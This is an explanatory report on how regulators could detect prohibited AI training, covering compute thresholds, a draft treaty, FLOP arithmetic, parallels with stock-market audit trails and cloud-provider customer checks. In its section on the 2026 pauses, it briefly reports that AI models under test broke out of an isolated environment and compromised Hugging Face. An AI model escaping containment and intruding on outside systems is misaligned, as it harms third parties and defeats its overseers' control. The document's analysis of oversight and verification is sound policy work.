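# Detecting prohibited AI development: monitoring, evidence and deterrence

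## What might be prohibited, and what traces a violation leaves

Detecting prohibited AI development means finding out that somebody has trained an AI model, or pursued a line of AI research, that a rule forbids. As of December 2026, most such rules exist only as proposals. The European Union and California attach duties to the training of very large models, while several bills in the US Congress and one draft treaty would forbid some of that training. All of these rules are hard to verify because the forbidden computation runs in a building full of machines doing lawful ones. The verifier (whoever checks compliance: a regulator, an auditor, an international body or another state) is normally outside that building, so it has to work from what the computation needs and what it leaves behind.

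### Training, inference and FLOP

A modern AI model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to process text or images. Training is the computation that sets the weights. The developer repeatedly feeds in data, measures the model's errors and adjusts the weights slightly. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request. Both consist mostly of multiplying and adding decimal numbers, and one such operation is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. The total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares this total to the distance of a car journey. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. "Compute" refers to both the work and the hardware that does it.

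That hardware is mostly AI chips, processors specialised for this kind of arithmetic. The usual unit of comparison is Nvidia's H100, and an "H100-equivalent" is any hardware with the same capacity as one H100. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Training and inference run on the same chips. Over the life of a popular model, inference can take far more compute than training did, so a data centre running at full capacity may be doing only inference for customers.

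### What the rules cover

Existing laws let developers train models of any size. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, such as evaluating the model's capabilities and reporting serious incidents. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and reserves its heavier duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. Legislators raised that figure from $100 million while the bill was in progress, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. A developer breaks these laws by failing to report a run or skipping the required steps.

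Congress has passed no equivalent. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would also start at 10^26 FLOP, according to the text published by the office of Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill of September 2025, has the same threshold and would require developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The AI Kill Switch Act uses financial thresholds instead of FLOP. It would cover systems that cost over $100 million to train at American cloud prices and that also earn large sums, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). To apply that test, a verifier would have to inspect the company's accounts as well as its computers.

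Newer proposals are stricter. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that were under consideration on 4 December, all of which would let the government block a dangerous model. They are a revised FRONTIER Act; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model; and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

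The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would ban some training outright. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system at or above 10^25 operations until a new federal department had its staff and rules. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, with no compute threshold. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Inspectors would have to test a model to find out whether it meets that description, because measuring computing use would not be enough.

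A third kind of rule would restrict research regardless of its scale. The SAFE draft comes close to this by letting a federal standards centre require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues interpret this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

None of these bills is law. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said the Sanders–Casar bill faced "long odds" in the Republican Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January, but President Trump has resisted broad federal oversight, and *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls the scope and timing of any legislation uncertain.

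### The draft treaty

The most detailed proposal for a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead and other states would join. No government has adopted it, and Scher and colleagues say the political will does not exist. It is still the best starting point because it spells out how a verifier would check each obligation.

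Training above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to report the run beforehand and show its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve in writing. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone could train without permission. A separate cap of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed before the treaty, since many of those already took more compute than the new limit allows and their weights are public. The limits are tight by current standards: DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the proposed maximum.

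The treaty would also require any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to sit in a declared facility, open to inspection. Each state would have 120 days to find and register its clusters and would update the register at least every 90 days. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to where they are installed. As MIRI's *Summary* explains, software is much harder to watch than hardware, and AI hardware passes through a few bottlenecks. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and the machines TSMC uses come from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. Another article would prohibit or control some research.

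### From chips to a threshold

Why 16 chips? The answer is a short piece of arithmetic. An H100 performs 990 trillion (9.9 × 10^14) operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and about twice as many in 8-bit arithmetic, where each number takes up half the space. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation, which they describe as realistic but optimistic. Half of the doubled speed is 9.9 × 10^14 again, and so:

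16 × 9.9 × 10^14 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second

10^22 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

A run of 10^24 FLOP is a hundred times larger and takes two years. The table applies the same assumptions to the other thresholds, and its last column gives the number of H100s needed to finish each run in 90 days.

| Training run | Where the line matters | Time on 16 H100s | H100s needed for 90 days |
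|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Draft treaty: approval and monitoring | 7.3 days | 1 or 2 |
| 10^23 FLOP | Draft treaty: ban on further training of older models | 73 days | 13 |
| 10^24 FLOP | Draft treaty: ban on new training | 2 years | 130 |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act duties; Sanders–Casar pause | 20 years | 1,300 |
| 10^26 FLOP | SB 53; FRONTIER Act | 200 years | 13,000 |

A run that triggers SB 53 needs an industrial site, but one that breaks the draft treaty needs only about 130 chips for three months, or roughly $4 million of hardware at the 2025 price. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether a search would find a site with 1,000 chips, and they expect detection to become quite difficult below 100.

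This is why the treaty depends so heavily on its hardware rule. Anyone who gathers 130 undeclared chips breaks the treaty before running a single operation, so an inspector who finds the chips need not establish what they computed. A developer who stays within the limit of 16 chips could reach the monitored band undetected in a week, but would need two years of uninterrupted work to reach the banned one. The estimate assumes today's chips and a single cluster working alone. Several small clusters cooperating over a network would shorten the time. The draft forbids this too, though compliance would be hard to check.

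### Why FLOP is a poor measure of danger

Legislators use training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, as a proxy for capability. Models trained with more compute make fewer errors and tend to be more capable, and a developer can estimate the total before training and a verifier can check it afterwards. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but they settle for compute because no one can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it exists.

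An AI model's measured performance can jump suddenly as training compute increases. While OpenAI was developing GPT-3, early versions scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, but at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP performance jumped well above chance. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. They may be right, but for many tasks what matters is a correct answer, and the jump would still have surprised a regulator.

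The more serious problem is that a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Developers keep finding better training methods, so a given capability needs less compute every year, by a factor of three according to Scher and colleagues. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that equates algorithmic progress with doubling compute every nine months, or about 2.5 times a year. At the faster rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little over four years. To restrict the same capabilities, the hardware limit would also have to fall, from 16 chips to about five after one year and two after the next. If this continued long enough, ordinary home computers would need monitoring too, which Scher and colleagues doubt is feasible or desirable. Their research restrictions are meant largely to prevent this. These rates are also averages, and some drops are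 sudden. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of about seven on its own.

The FRONTIER Act would let a regulator raise the compute threshold by rule, according to a section-by-section summary from Trahan's office. Raising it spares small companies as computing gets cheaper, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it. The Sanders–Casar bill would have the new department adjust its threshold every year. In an emergency, the treaty's technical body could change a threshold immediately for thirty days, after which the leading states would have to agree.

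There is also no agreed way to count training compute. Most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the first phase, in which a model learns from broad data. The EU AI Act counts all compute meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. The same model can therefore be above the threshold on one count and below it on the other. To prove a violation, a verifier needs a rule that specifies which count applies.

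For these reasons, the law-journal article recommends treating a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. This seems right for the EU and California, where a badly set threshold creates unnecessary paperwork or lets a model through without a review. It suits a ban much less well, because the same error forbids a harmless model or makes a dangerous one legal. The treaty's limits are low, which in effect means forbidding many harmless models to avoid allowing dangerous ones.

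### The traces

Some evidence exists before a training run begins. Buying, shipping and installing the chips leaves sales records, customs papers and technicians who remember the job. A large cluster also needs a building, cooling and a grid connection. All of this evidence lasts well beyond the run, so verifiers can use it to spot preparations for a run or to investigate a past one. However, it only shows the capacity to train a model. Finding a warehouse of undeclared chips would prove a violation of a rule on declaring chips, but not that anyone had trained a model on them.

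Other traces appear during the run itself. The chips draw power and give off heat in patterns that depend on the job. Data moves between chips, and between sites if the developer has split the run across several. Real-time monitoring depends on these traces, and can raise an alert while the run is still going. Some of them disappear when the run ends, so unless someone measures them at the time, there may be nothing left to measure.

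Logs are created during the run and remain available afterwards if the operator (whoever controls the data centre) keeps them. They can show which job ran on which chips and for how long, in far more detail than a power meter can. But the operator under suspicion usually wrote the logs, so retrospective monitoring, the reconstruction of past activity, has to compare them with records that the operator did not write, such as electricity bills.

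Engineers are also a source of evidence, because they know what they trained and why, both during the run and for years afterwards. They may be the main source when the prohibited research needs little compute.

A finished model can fit on a few disks, so a developer can move it far more easily than the machines that produced it. But a hidden model is of limited use to its owner, and once it is used, its capabilities provide evidence. An inspector with access to the model can learn more. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would check that monitored runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar technique would suggest that somebody had been doing restricted research.

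### The pauses of 2026

Until the summer of 2026, these were questions for specialists. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed intrusions of their own. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). After another incident in September, it announced a wider pause covering its most capable models, Press Trust of India reported.

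Calls for a general slowdown came at the same time. Employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking governments to "pace" frontier development, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

An outsider probably could not have checked that OpenAI really stopped. The pauses applied to certain kinds of work on certain models, and a company can stop one training job while still serving customers from the same buildings, so little need change that is visible from the road or by satellite. The evidence that would settle the matter is in internal logs and in what employees know, and outsiders had no general right to either. Fist, Khan and colleagues found in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that the vast majority of information on a related subject, the use of AI to automate AI research, falls under no disclosure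 requirement, so companies release it voluntarily in a limited way or keep it to themselves.

There was also no established body of auditors to ask. California's legislators had removed mandatory independent audits from SB 53 before it passed. The accord that the heads of the main AI companies signed with Trump in September provides for outside auditors, but it is voluntary, as Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) points out. The White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire them, four months after the August pause. An auditor will be able to confirm the pause only if someone kept a trustworthy record in August of which jobs ran on which chips.

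## How stock markets are watched, and what an equivalent record for AI would hold

US stock markets already keep the kind of record an auditor would need to confirm OpenAI's pause. The Consolidated Audit Trail is a database of orders to buy or sell American shares and listed options, including orders that traders changed or cancelled. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets, searches it when investigating a trader. So do the stock exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates brokers under the SEC's oversight.

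### From an order to a linked record

Regulators wanted a single database because the older records were hard to combine. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), regulators for decades sent brokers questionnaires printed on blue paper. An electronic version of these "blue sheets" dates from the late 1980s and is still in use, but it covers only completed trades. Other records covered parts of the market in more detail, but investigators following one order through several of them sometimes had to match the entries by hand.

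In 2010, a "flash crash" wiped nearly $1 trillion off American shares before prices recovered, according to Accounting Today. In 2012, the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build one record for the whole market, which they finished in July 2024.

When an investor orders 10,000 shares, her broker reports the order to the database with a time stamp, and reports again when it sends 6,000 shares to one exchange and 4,000 to another. Each exchange reports that it received its part of the order and what happened to it next. If the investor cancels the last 1,000 shares, the cancellation is another reportable event. Every event has an identifier, which FINRA CAT, the FINRA subsidiary that runs the database, uses to link the events into a record of the order from start to finish. The sender and the receiver both report each transfer, so if a broker leaves one out, the exchange's report will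 have no match.

The chain also has to lead to a customer. The broker converts the customer's social security or taxpayer number into a code and submits only the code. A separate, isolated part of the system converts that code into an identifier, which should be the same at every broker. An analyst can then follow one person's trading across the market without knowing who the person is. This works less well for foreigners, since somebody with several government IDs may have several identifiers. The database used to hold names and addresses as well, but in January 2026 the SEC approved their removal. A regulator who wants a name now has to ask the broker, usually through the electronic blue sheets.

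The system is much bigger and more expensive than planned. It was expected in the 2016 plan to take in about 14.6 trillion records a year, but in 2024 it took in 154 trillion events, or roughly 600 billion per trading day. The SEC had estimated running costs of $55.8 million a year, but the initial 2025 budget exceeded $248 million. The exchanges have since reduced costs, and Consolidated Audit Trail, LLC's *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2026) puts 2026 expenses at $147.0 million.

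Much of the saving comes from keeping less data and processing it later. The exchanges may now delete everything older than three years, and options dealers' price quotes after six months. The system was already cheap per event. The SEC's order approving the latest cuts (2026) gives cloud fees of $135 million for 2024, which is less than a dollar per million events. FINRA figures reposted by Mondo Visione put average daily trading in listed shares at $828 billion in 2025. At that volume, this year's budget comes to about 70 cents per million dollars of shares traded, excluding what brokers spend on preparing the reports.

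On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to take over the system from its 29 owners and fund it with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would keep reporting substantially the same information, according to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*. The public can comment until 25 January 2027 (Legis1, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*, 2026). Accounting Today reported in August that changes were unlikely before late 2027.

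This history suggests that an AI record would take a long time to build. The draft treaty described earlier gives states 120 days to register their clusters, which may be feasible for a list of buildings. A linked record of what every cluster did would take more work. The exchanges needed twelve years to build theirs, even though every reporting firm already answered to a regulator.

### Alerts and triage

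Software screens the trading records first. In December 2023, FINRA said it was analysing more than 500 billion market events a day. A trader can place orders in one market to profit in another, so FINRA monitors trading across exchanges and across shares, options and bonds, as it told Congress in April (FINRA, 2026).

Each surveillance program looks for a particular pattern. In "spoofing", for example, a trader places large orders with no intention of completing them. A big sell order makes other people expect the price to fall, so they sell more cheaply; the spoofer buys from them and cancels the sell order. A program can look for customers who repeatedly do this within seconds, but it needs records of cancelled orders, which the blue sheets leave out. Similarly, if an AI record covered only completed training runs, a developer could evade it by stopping a forbidden run just before the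 end and keeping the weights.

An analyst then decides whether the alert points to misconduct. The trader may have cancelled because of news that broke a moment earlier, or may do the same thing every day for a lawful reason. The analyst checks the news and the customer's past trading, and may ask the broker to explain the trades and identify the customer. A few cases go on to enforcement. FINRA can discipline the brokers who are its members, but it has to refer cases against outside investors to the SEC.

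Some alerts only lead to a correction. FINRA's *Expanding Rapid Remediation* counts 602 alerts resolved this way in 2025 and another 162 in the first quarter of 2026. They concern problems such as late or inaccurate reports and have little to do with fraud. The corrections are still necessary because investigators cannot rely on a record full of mistakes.

Brokers and fund managers also run surveillance, and they struggle to set alert thresholds. A-Team Insight's *Real-Time Surveillance is Still a Misnomer, but AI is Shortening the Window* quotes Jason Shiu, a surveillance manager at the fund company Vanguard. His team prepared for a flood of alerts in April after American tariff announcements, but the surge came a month later, because of events outside the United States. A fixed threshold flags any unusual market activity, most of which is lawful. A fixed threshold on computing use would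 likewise flag an AI company whose use doubled overnight because it had launched a popular product.

### How quickly anyone looks

Software can raise an alert the second a trade goes through, but somebody has to be free to review it. Justin Nathan, head of surveillance at the firm DimeTrades, said at the same event that many firms would be glad to review an alert within ten days.

The audit trail is slow by design. Brokers and exchanges must report a Monday trade by 8 a.m. on Tuesday, and FINRA CAT tells them about errors by noon. Regulators get the raw data by 8 a.m. on Wednesday. Firms submit corrections by 8 a.m. on Thursday, and the corrected, linked version is due the following Tuesday. The system also had to produce a first set of links by noon on the day after the trade, until the SEC waived that deadline in September 2025 to save money. Each exchange can watch its own order book live,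 but not the rest of the market.

A few controls work immediately. If the S&P 500 share index falls by 7% in a day, trading in all American shares normally stops for 15 minutes. Individual shares have price bands, and trading in a share pauses if its price gets stuck at the edge of its band. Brokers must also check orders before sending them to an exchange, and block any that exceed a client's credit limit or look like typing errors.

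All of these controls compare a number with a limit, so they require no judgement about anyone's motives. An AI equivalent could be built into the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips, and refuse to start any job above a certain size without a permit. This would prevent accidental violations, but a dishonest operator could replace the scheduler, whereas a trader cannot switch off the exchange's controls.

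### The European duty to report

European law gives firms more of the responsibility. Under Article 16 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, anyone who professionally arranges or carries out trades must have systems for spotting suspicious ones. If a firm reasonably suspects insider dealing or market manipulation, it must notify its national regulator "without delay". The duty also covers orders and attempted abuse. Banks have a similar duty to report suspected money laundering.

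Firms are in a good position to do this because they know things that order records don't contain. A broker may know that a client works for a company about to be bought, or remember that the client sounded unusually certain on the phone.

Regulators in 30 countries received 5,981 of these reports in 2024, 8% fewer than the year before, according to the *Report On Suspicious Transaction and Order Reports (STORs)* (2025) from ESMA, the EU's markets authority. They also received 782 notifications that did not qualify as formal reports. Investment firms sent 76% of the combined total, and 57% of that total concerned suspected insider dealing. The UK has kept its own version of the system since Brexit. Its financial regulator, the FCA, received 3,806 reports in 2025, 82% of them about insider dealing. It had received 4,528 in 2024, according to A-Team Insight's *ACA Insights from FCA 2024 STORS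 Report (Insider Dealing Dominates)*.

These figures are a poor guide to how much abuse there is. The UK accounted for 43% of the European total in 2018, probably more because London's markets are large than because its traders are less honest. But people can read a few thousand reports a year, and each report comes with a reason for suspicion, which a pattern-matching program cannot supply in the same way.

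### Working backwards from a merger

Insider trading means, roughly, trading on important confidential information in breach of a duty. The trade looks like any other when it is made, so an investigator usually has to wait until the information becomes public and then examine earlier trades. The following case is invented, but it uses kinds of records that exist.

A company's shares are trading at $35. On Monday morning it announces that a competitor will buy it for $50 a share, and the price jumps. Anyone who bought the week before has made a lot of money, and anyone who bought call options has made far more. (A call option is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, so it can multiply in value when the share price rises.)

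The investigator starts with everyone who bought in the weeks before the announcement. Most have an obvious innocent explanation, because index funds buy constantly and some investors have bought this share every month for years. That leaves a short list of customers who acted out of character, such as by putting most of their savings into options that would have expired worthless in a month. The customer identifier links purchases that one person spread over three brokers.

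Investigators then identify the customers from the blue sheets, which list each one's name, address, taxpayer number and employer, as well as the date the account was opened. An account only eight days old would merit a closer look, as would a customer who works for the law firm that drafted the merger agreement.

Usually the link is less direct, and the investigator needs a second list, of the people who knew about the deal. The company and its banks and lawyers can say who worked on it and when each person found out. Comparing the two lists may turn up a shared surname, address or former employer. For example, one of the lawyers might have joined the deal on 3 March and her brother-in-law might have bought options on the 6th, with phone records showing a call between them on the 5th.

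None of this proves what they talked about, and the brother-in-law might have read a rumour. But the investigator began with thousands of buyers and now has one phone call to ask about, mostly by using a trading record that was complete before anyone became suspicious.

### Working backwards from a model

In the AI case, the surprise would be a model that is better than it should be. Suppose a company that has declared 100 H100s releases one as capable as models trained with 10^25 FLOP. At the speed assumed earlier, 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each chip, the arithmetic is:

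10^25 ÷ (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 10^10 chip-seconds, or 2.8 million chip-hours

The company's 100 chips would need more than three years of uninterrupted work to supply that. So where did the computing come from?

The company may have used less compute than the investigator thinks. If its methods are three times as efficient as everyone else's, it needed about 940,000 chip-hours, which its own chips could deliver in 13 months. It might also have trained its model to imitate another model's answers, which is known as distillation and takes much less compute than training from scratch. Like the brother-in-law's rumour, these are alternative explanations that an investigator would have to rule out.

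Investigators would therefore look for roughly one to three million unexplained chip-hours. These may have been used at a cloud provider, under a subsidiary's name, or in a data centre that reported more inference than its customers would explain. Staff records can narrow the search. If eight engineers moved to an unnamed project in March, and a cluster's unexplained work began in April, the dates matter in the same way as the lawyer's phone call. Investigators can also trace the training data, since the company must have bought, downloaded or generated it. Millions of stored answers from a rival's model would point to distillation.

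This reconstruction is weaker than the one for the merger because a model's capabilities give only a rough idea of the compute used to train it, whereas a trader's profit is known to the cent. The investigator also knows from the merger announcement which weeks to examine. A developer might release a model a year after training it, when some of the engineers will have left, so an AI record would need to last several years. The audit trail's three-year limit would be a reasonable minimum.

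A bigger problem is that there may never be a surprise to work backwards from, because a developer can keep a model secret and use it for its own research. An inside trader, by contrast, has to sell in the same market to make money.

### The fields

An equivalent record for AI would need at least the six fields in the table. The last column lists evidence a verifier could compare with each entry.

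| Field | What it would hold | Stock-market equivalent | Evidence to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Model and serial number of every chip used | Exchange or other trading venue | Sales records, register of chips |
| Operator | Who controls the data centre, and where it is | Broker | Register of facilities, electricity contract |
| Customer | An identifier that is the same at every operator | Customer identifier | Contracts and payments |
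| Job | Job number, declared purpose, and any earlier job it continues | Order identifier and links | Code, saved copies of the model |
| Start and end | Times, including pauses and changes in the number of chips | Time stamps, changes, cancellations | Power use over the same hours |
| Amount of compute | Total FLOP, and how the operator counted it | Number of shares | Chips × time × speed |

Comparing fields can reveal a false entry. Suppose an operator reports that 1,024 H100s worked on one job for 14.5 days. At the usual speed, that comes to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is over the draft treaty's limit. If the operator reports only 10^23 FLOP, the expensive chips would have had to run at about 4% of their maximum 8-bit speed for two weeks, which is possible but would justify an inspection.

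The job field is the hardest to define. Chips usually fail at some point during a long training run, and engineers restart it from a saved copy of the weights, often with a different number of chips. If each restart counted as a new job, the operator in the example could report two jobs of about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, both under the limit. So each entry has to name any earlier job whose weights the new job started from, much as the audit trail connects the parts of an order. An operator could leave out this link, but an inspector who found the saved weights could test whether one model was trained from the other.

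The customer field could follow the SEC's rule on large traders. Anyone who trades two million shares or $20 million in a day, or ten times as much in a month, must register with the SEC for an ID number and give that number to each of their brokers. An AI version would apply to anyone who uses more than a certain number of chip-hours a month across all providers. Without it, a developer could split its work among ten cloud companies and look like a medium-sized customer to each.

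Data volume should not be an obstacle. If a million chips each sent one reading a minute, they would produce 1.44 billion records a day, a tiny fraction of what the audit trail handles. At the audit trail's cloud cost per event, a year of these records would cost about half a million dollars. Multiple formats could be more of a problem. FINRA CAT accepts reports in several formats, and SEC staff say converting them makes the data harder to process and interpret, so an AI record would do better to use a single format from the start.

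### Where the comparison breaks down

A trading record shows that someone bought 1,000 shares, but an insider's purchase looks like anyone else's, so an investigator still has to find out why the buyer made it. With a computing job, the investigator must first find out what the job did, because the word "inference" in the job field is only the operator's claim.

FINRA has also been able to learn what manipulation looks like from many real cases. AI has no such cases yet, so the first surveillance programs would have to rely on simulated violations and guesswork, and no one knows how many false alarms they would raise.

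Confidentiality is also harder to maintain for AI than for stock trading. Replacing names with codes protects ordinary investors because there are millions of them. Only a handful of companies can use 100,000 chips at once, and anyone in the industry could guess which is which. A competitor who saw a list of their computing jobs would also learn what they were working on, months before release. Stock orders usually stop being sensitive much sooner.

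The most important difference is that a hidden share trade has little value to the buyer. Trades in listed shares pass through a central clearing house, which settles who owns what, and a buyer who stayed outside the system would have trouble proving she owned the shares. An AI developer can use the weights from a secret training run without anyone's recognition, and they work as well as those from a declared run. Even a complete record of declared jobs would therefore miss any run on chips the verifier doesn't know about.

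A stock trade has a buyer and a seller, usually with separate brokers, and the exchange reports it as well. An AI training job may have no second party. If a company trains on its own chips in its own building, the only outsider with any record of the job is the electricity supplier, which knows how much power was used but not what it was used for. The market model fits rented computing much better, because the cloud provider has its own logs and invoices and risks its business if it lies for a customer.

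## Customer checks and suspicious-activity reports by cloud providers

Governments require banks to identify their customers, monitor their transactions and report anything suspicious. Some researchers want cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power, to have similar duties. Egan and Heim (2023) based their proposal, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, directly on the banking rules.

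### How banks watch their customers

Money laundering means making criminal income look lawful. Suppose a drug dealer buys a car wash and deposits his drug money in its account as if customers had paid it. To the bank, the deposits look like a car wash's ordinary income.

When a company opens an account, the bank has to verify that the company exists and identify its "beneficial owners", the people who control it or, under the usual American definition, own at least 25% of it. The bank asks about them because the person named on the form may be standing in for someone else. It then gives the customer a risk rating and, if the rating is high, asks more questions, such as where the money to buy the business came from.

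Software then monitors the account. If a car wash with two bays deposits $90,000 during a rainy April, the software may raise an alert. An analyst reviews the account, and if there is no good explanation, the bank sends a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. The bank must not tell the customer about the report. FinCEN is a financial intelligence unit, an office that collects these reports and passes them to investigators. Most countries have one. The Financial Action Task Force, an international body, sets common standards and publishes a list of countries that fall short.

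American banks must also report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, whether or not they look suspicious. Some customers responded by splitting their deposits into smaller ones. This is called "structuring" and is now a crime in itself.

Regulators barely enforced banks' reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Then a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports, according to Egan and Heim.

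### What the reports achieve

FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, according to its annual review. That is roughly 12,600 a day, so investigators mostly search the reports for names they already have.

Banks rarely hear back about the suspicious activity reports they file. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 of them for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017, these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 reports, so analysts dismissed about 96% of the alerts. At the banks that kept track, law enforcement made follow-up inquiries about a median of 4% of reports. The share that investigators used is probably higher, because the banks want lighter rules and an investigator can use a report without contacting the bank. But Europol, the EU's police agency, also found a low rate in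 *From Suspicion to Action* (2017). Investigators followed up about 10% of European reports, a figure that had not changed since 2006.

None of these figures reveals how much laundering the banks missed, or how many criminals stayed away because of the checks.

The system is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial companies spent $40.7 billion fighting financial crime in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. The estimate comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software. The American figure is nearly 180 times FinCEN's 2024 budget of $229 million, though it covers much more than writing reports.

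### Crying wolf

Előd Takáts's *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) offers an explanation for why banks file so many reports that nobody follows up. A bank is often unsure whether a payment is criminal, and the government cannot observe how suspicious the bank was. The bank may be fined if it fails to report a payment that turns out to be laundering, but if it reports an innocent customer, it loses only the cost of filing.

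A bank that wants to save money will therefore file a report whenever

chance of laundering × chance that a missed case comes to light × fine > cost of filing

In an invented example, a bank handles a million payments, of which 1,000 are laundering. About 2,000 payments look very suspicious, and a quarter of those are laundering. Another 40,000 look slightly odd, and 1% of those are laundering. The other 958,000 look normal, but 100 of them are laundering. Filing a report costs $100, and a missed case has a 10% chance of being discovered. Investigators have time to check 2,000 payments, and the reports don't show how suspicious the bank found each one.

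| Fine for a missed case | Bank reports if the chance of laundering is above | Reports filed | Criminal payments found in 2,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10% | 2,000 | 500 |
| $200,000 | 0.5% | 42,000 | 43 |
| $20 million | 0.005% | 1,000,000 | 2 |

With the highest fine, the bank reports everything, and investigators do no better than if they picked payments at random. A very low fine doesn't work either, because the bank has no reason to monitor its customers. Takáts suggests charging banks a fee for each report. In this example, a fee of just over $20,000 would stop the bank from reporting the slightly odd payments even if the fine stayed at $20 million.

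Real reports include a written explanation, so investigators can sort them better than the example allows. But the incentive does exist, and a law that heavily fined cloud providers for every missed training run would create it too.

### Giving cloud providers the job

Egan and Heim propose that cloud providers check only customers who use about as much compute as it takes to train the largest models of the time. In 2023, only a handful of companies used that much. Each customer would have to provide its registration documents, the names of its directors and beneficial owners, and a general description of what it wanted the computing for. The provider would check the names against government registers and keep records of which customers it had accepted or refused.

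The provider would then add up the customer's chip-hours, as it already does for billing. At the speed assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 28 million H100-hours. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, or about 14 million and 22 million hours. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. The provider would usually know about such a customer much earlier, because customers who want thousands of linked chips have to negotiate with its sales staff.

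Chip-hours give only an upper limit on the compute used to train any one model, since the customer may have trained several small models or left some chips idle. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers to examine what else a provider can learn without reading the customer's code or data.

| Information | Does the provider have it already? | What it can show | Can the customer disguise it? |
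|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details | Yes | Who the customer claims to be | Yes, much of it |
| Chips rented and hours used | Yes, for billing | The most compute the customer could have used | Hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Usually, for maintenance | Signs of training or inference | Yes, but the work becomes less efficient |
| How busy each chip is | Some providers do | The same signs in more detail | Yes, but the work becomes less efficient |
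| Code, data and model | No | What the job actually does | |

Heim and colleagues also propose that customers declare what their large jobs are for, so that the provider can check the declarations against its measurements. Suppose a customer says it is renting 13,000 H100s to run a chatbot, but for three months the machines exchange huge amounts of data with each other and almost none with the internet. That traffic doesn't fit the declared use. The provider would ask for an explanation, as a bank would, and report the customer if the answer made no sense.

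Egan and Heim list other reasons to report a customer. It may be on a sanctions list, have unclear sources of funding, or have asked for far more compute than today's leading models need. Many of their reasons concern links to particular countries, because they were writing mainly about export controls. For enforcing a ban on training, the mismatch between the customer's declared purpose and its actual use would matter most, but it is also the hardest to establish. Some experimental programs have distinguished types of AI work with 95% accuracy, but Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when the result is a report to a regulator.

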